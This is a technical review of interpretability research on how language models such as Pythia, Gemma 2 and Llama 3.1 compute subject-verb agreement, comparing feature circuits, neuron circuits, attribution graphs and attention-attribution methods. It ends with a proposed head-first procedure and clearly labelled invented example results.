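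The approximation on the right estimates the effects of all features at once, using two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass. Suppose a plural feature has an activation of 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers", and the gradient at 0 is 0.4. The estimated effect is then 1.2. But if the gradient shrinks steadily to zero as the activation rises to 3, the true effect is only 0.6. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which here meant averaging the gradient over ten points between the two values. This method was noticeably more accurate in the earliest layers. They kept the features whose estimated effects were above a threshold, and chose the connections between them in a similar way.

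To test a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average and measured how much of the verb preference survived:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every unit set to its average. In Pythia 70M, about 100 features and error terms were enough to reproduce more than half of the behaviour, and in Gemma 2 2B about 500 were enough. Using neurons instead of features, reproducing half of the behaviour took about 1,500 units in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. These figures exclude the first third of each model, where components respond to specific words and a circuit found on one set of nouns may not transfer to another.

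The feature counts make the method look somewhat better than it is, because an error term counts as a single unit even though it is a whole vector containing everything the autoencoder missed. In an earlier version of the paper, the errors accounted for only 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia's vectors, yet removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, found that removing them from an agreement circuit in Gemma 2 2B completely destroyed its performance. Some of the grammar may therefore be in the errors, which nobody can label.

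### Two agreement circuits

Marks and colleagues labelled two smaller circuits by hand, for sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", which continue with "has". The circuit has 86 units in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, with a faithfulness of only 0.21 in each. In both models, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. Others respond to the beginning or end of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the clause's last word.

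Gemma has another group of features that track the number of a noun phrase's main noun and stay active until the phrase ends. One would expect such features if the number of "girl" reached the verb through intermediate words, though the circuit doesn't show which heads keep them active.

The larger circuit in Gemma is weak evidence that bigger models use more components to compute agreement. Gemma has 26 layers and Pythia has 6, so a feature that persists in the residual stream can be counted more times in Gemma. The two models also come from different developers, and their features were extracted with different kinds of autoencoder.

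### Circuits of ordinary neurons

The poor result for neurons depended on which values were counted as neurons. Marks and colleagues used the entries of each layer's output vector. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the entries of the longer vector inside each MLP block, which are also the neurons in Yao and colleagues' circuit. Each of these entries passes through its own nonlinear function, which may lead individual entries to take on distinct roles.

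The tests on Llama 3.1 8B used the same four types of agreement sentence, with 300 pairs for finding each circuit and 40 for evaluating it. Circuits of inner neurons were about a hundredth the size of circuits of output entries. With integrated gradients, the inner-neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of learned features, but with relevance patching the difference disappeared.

| Study | Model | Units | Circuit size | Behaviour recovered |
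|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia 70M | Features | 100 | More than half |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia 70M | Output entries | 1,500 | Half |
| Marks and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Features | 500 | More than half |
| Marks and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Output entries | 50,000 | Half |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Inner MLP neurons | 200 | Nearly all |

Two hundred neurons are less than 0.05% of the 458,752 in Llama 3.1 8B. However, "nearly all" refers only to what the MLP neurons contribute. Arora and colleagues set the other neurons to their averages but left all the attention heads working. The score is 0 when every MLP neuron is at its average and 1 when the 200 neurons restore what the model loses in that condition, so it doesn't measure how much the model needs its heads.

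The list of neurons still gives some evidence of what the attention heads do. For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neurons include 14 at "secretaries", four at "near" and many more at "cars". Three of the four at "near" are also among the 14 at "secretaries", and one of these responds to plural nouns in several languages. Attention has evidently copied the subject's grammatical number to the preposition, as it does in Pythia 1B.

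Researchers disagree about whether learned features are still worth the effort. Crowdworkers found features easier to interpret than neurons in Pythia, but the neurons in that comparison were output entries. Ameisen and colleagues found that learned features outperformed neurons on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison used only neurons above an activation threshold, although it could have traced neurons with the same gradient-based method as the features. Neurons can also be hard to interpret. The automatic description of one high-scoring neuron at "secretaries" mentions production processes in the chemical industry and has no obvious link to number. Although the circuit has few neurons, recovering just over 80% of the behaviour took about 100,000 connections between them, which is too many to inspect.

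### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes a vector, but it does not compute anything for the model. A transcoder does. It receives the residual stream that an MLP block would receive and predicts the block's output through a sparse code, so it can take the block's place. Ameisen and colleagues used a version in which a feature at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers:

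$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero. In the best case, a small 18-layer model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks chose the same next token as the original model about half the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens.

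To explain one particular prediction, they add the transcoders' errors back in and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. The model's output is then exactly right, and each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. For a source feature $s$ at one word and a target feature $t$ at another, with a single head between them, the arrow's weight is

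$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \cdot \alpha \cdot \big(w_t^{\top} W_O W_V\, v_s\big)$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $\alpha$ the head's attention weight, $v_s$ the direction the source writes and $w_t$ the direction to which the target responds.

Suppose a "singular noun" feature at "key" has an activation of 2, a head at "cabinets" gives "key" an attention weight of 0.8, and the last factor is 1.5. The graph then has an arrow of weight $2 \times 0.8 \times 1.5 = 2.4$ from "singular noun" to a feature that promotes singular verbs. Both ends of the arrow are MLP features, and the head appears only as the constant 0.8.

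Such graphs are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether MLP blocks have taken over a relation. Counting the graph's features would credit all of them to MLP blocks, although the arrow would vanish without the head. The graph also doesn't show why the value is 0.8. A head that recognises subjects and a head that always attends three words back could produce the same arrow, and a study of syntactic dependencies needs to distinguish between them.

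Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes some graphs essentially useless. In one of their examples, Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. The circuit of 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B has the same limitation, because relevance patching also freezes attention weights.

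### Explaining why a head attends

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the vector $x_q$ at the attending word and the vector $x_k$ at the other word. If autoencoders have split both vectors into features, the score splits into pairs:

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i\sum_j f_i(x_q)\,f_j(x_k)\;v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,v_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

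Here $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top}W_K$. In an invented example, a head operates at "cabinets", where a feature for "a verb may come next" has an activation of 2. "Key" has a "subject" feature with an activation of 3, and the two feature directions interact with a strength of 0.5, which adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score for "key". "Cabinets" also has an "inside a prepositional phrase" feature with an activation of 3, which interacts with the verb feature with a strength of −0.2 and adds −1.2 to the score for "cabinets". If nothing else contributes, and ignoring the usual scaling, "key" gets about 98.5% of the attention that the two words share. A researcher could then say that the head attends to "key" because "key" is the subject.

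The method also calculates how much each attention head contributes to a given arrow. This requires autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that no arrow passes through more than one layer of attention. The disadvantage is that contributions through MLP blocks are no longer linear, and the explanation may hold only for the sentence being analyzed.

In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunts' names instead. They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to get this result. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which they suspect is a sign of self-repair.

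Two things would complicate an analysis of subjects or objects. The softmax normalizes attention scores across words, so a head may attend to "key" mainly because something lowers the score for "cabinets", and the method does not automatically identify such cases. Many models, including Pythia and Llama, also use rotary position embeddings, which make the score depend on the distance between words as well as on their features. A head that selects words by distance could therefore appear to respond to a feature that is merely common at that distance.

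Other work studies the same question without a full dictionary of features. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a word. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts, and applies this method to categories of meaning and to features that bind items together. A natural next step would be to apply either method to a head that links verbs to their subjects.

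If larger models spread a relation over many heads, studying one head at a time may also be the wrong approach. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, in which each feature has an attention pattern combined from several heads. A relation that eight heads carry together could appear as one feature. Kamath and colleagues considered this design but found that its errors built up from layer to layer.

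### Features in larger models

All these methods become harder to use as models grow. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training cross-layer transcoders takes about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B. Training takes 18 times as long for a model 4.5 times as large because the estimate for the larger model also includes more features and more training text.

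Reconstruction also tends to get worse in larger models. In the 18-layer model, 10 million features left an error of about 11.5%. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features left an error of 21.7%, even though more of them were active at each token (235 on average, against 88). If the unexplained part grows with the model, a circuit in the larger model can lose attention-related or MLP-related steps because no feature represents them.

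A larger dictionary tends to replace a general feature with several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. In the same way, a single "plural subject" feature in a small dictionary could become separate features for people, animals and tools in a large one. The circuit would then have more parts even though the model was the same. A comparison between model sizes should therefore repeat the analysis with dictionaries of several widths.

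Arora and colleagues come closest to tracing a syntactic circuit in this much detail at several model sizes with one method. Besides Llama, they tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B on agreement, and inner neurons again gave much smaller circuits than output entries. But they used the Gemma models only to compare kinds of units, and do not report whether the neurons in the two models have the same functions or which heads supply them. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* also covers agreement, but it trains a mask that switches features on and off instead of ranking them with gradients. This produces smaller circuits, so comparing its results with those of Marks and colleagues would confuse the effect of a better search with a difference between models.

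### One relation in a small and a large model

The existing methods are enough for a direct comparison if researchers start with the heads and turn to neurons and features afterwards. Pythia 410M and 1.4B, with 384 heads each, are a good pair. For agreement after phrases such as "The guard near the doctors", the steps would be:

1. Write pairs that differ only in the subject's number, and set half of them aside. Measure the agreement gap of each model on both sentences of each pair, $G^b$ and $G^s$.
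2. Find the heads. Give one head at a time the output it has at "doctors" on the partner sentence, and rank all 384 by how far the gap moves towards $G^s$. Alignment scores are unsuitable for this step because they can miss important heads.
3. Patch the heads together, adding them in order of rank until the gap has moved halfway. As a check, patch all the heads at "doctors" in every layer.
4. Trace the inputs. Exchange what the chosen heads copy from one word at a time, to separate the direct link to "guard" from copies at "near". Then remove candidate features, such as "subject", from the heads' keys only, and measure whether attention to "guard" falls.
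5. Trace the outputs. Rank the neurons at "doctors" with relevance patching. Patch the heads again while holding the top neurons at their original values, to measure how much of the effect passes through them.
6. Repeat the measurements on the unused pairs, and on sentences with new nouns, relative clauses and adverbs, without choosing new heads or neurons.

In the step 3 check, patching every head must move the gap exactly 100% of the way in both models, because both sentences end in the same word. Any other result means the code has a mistake.

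The table gives invented results for the first half of the procedure. Percentages show how much the gap has changed as a share of the possible change. For example, a change from 3.0 to −0.6 is 3.6 out of a possible 6.0, or 60%.

| Measurement | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before patching | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Best head patched | −0.6 (60%) | 2.0 (25%) |
| Best four heads patched | −1.2 (70%) | −0.4 (55%) |
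| All heads patched | −3.0 (100%) | −4.0 (100%) |
| Share of the chosen heads' effect that comes directly from the subject | 70% | 40% |

With these numbers, the larger model would rely less on its best head and pass more of the information through other words, but it would still depend on attention for all of it. Attribution graphs of the two models might show only that the larger one had more MLP features.

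Repeating the procedure on the ten training runs of Pythia 410M would show how much the first column varies by chance.
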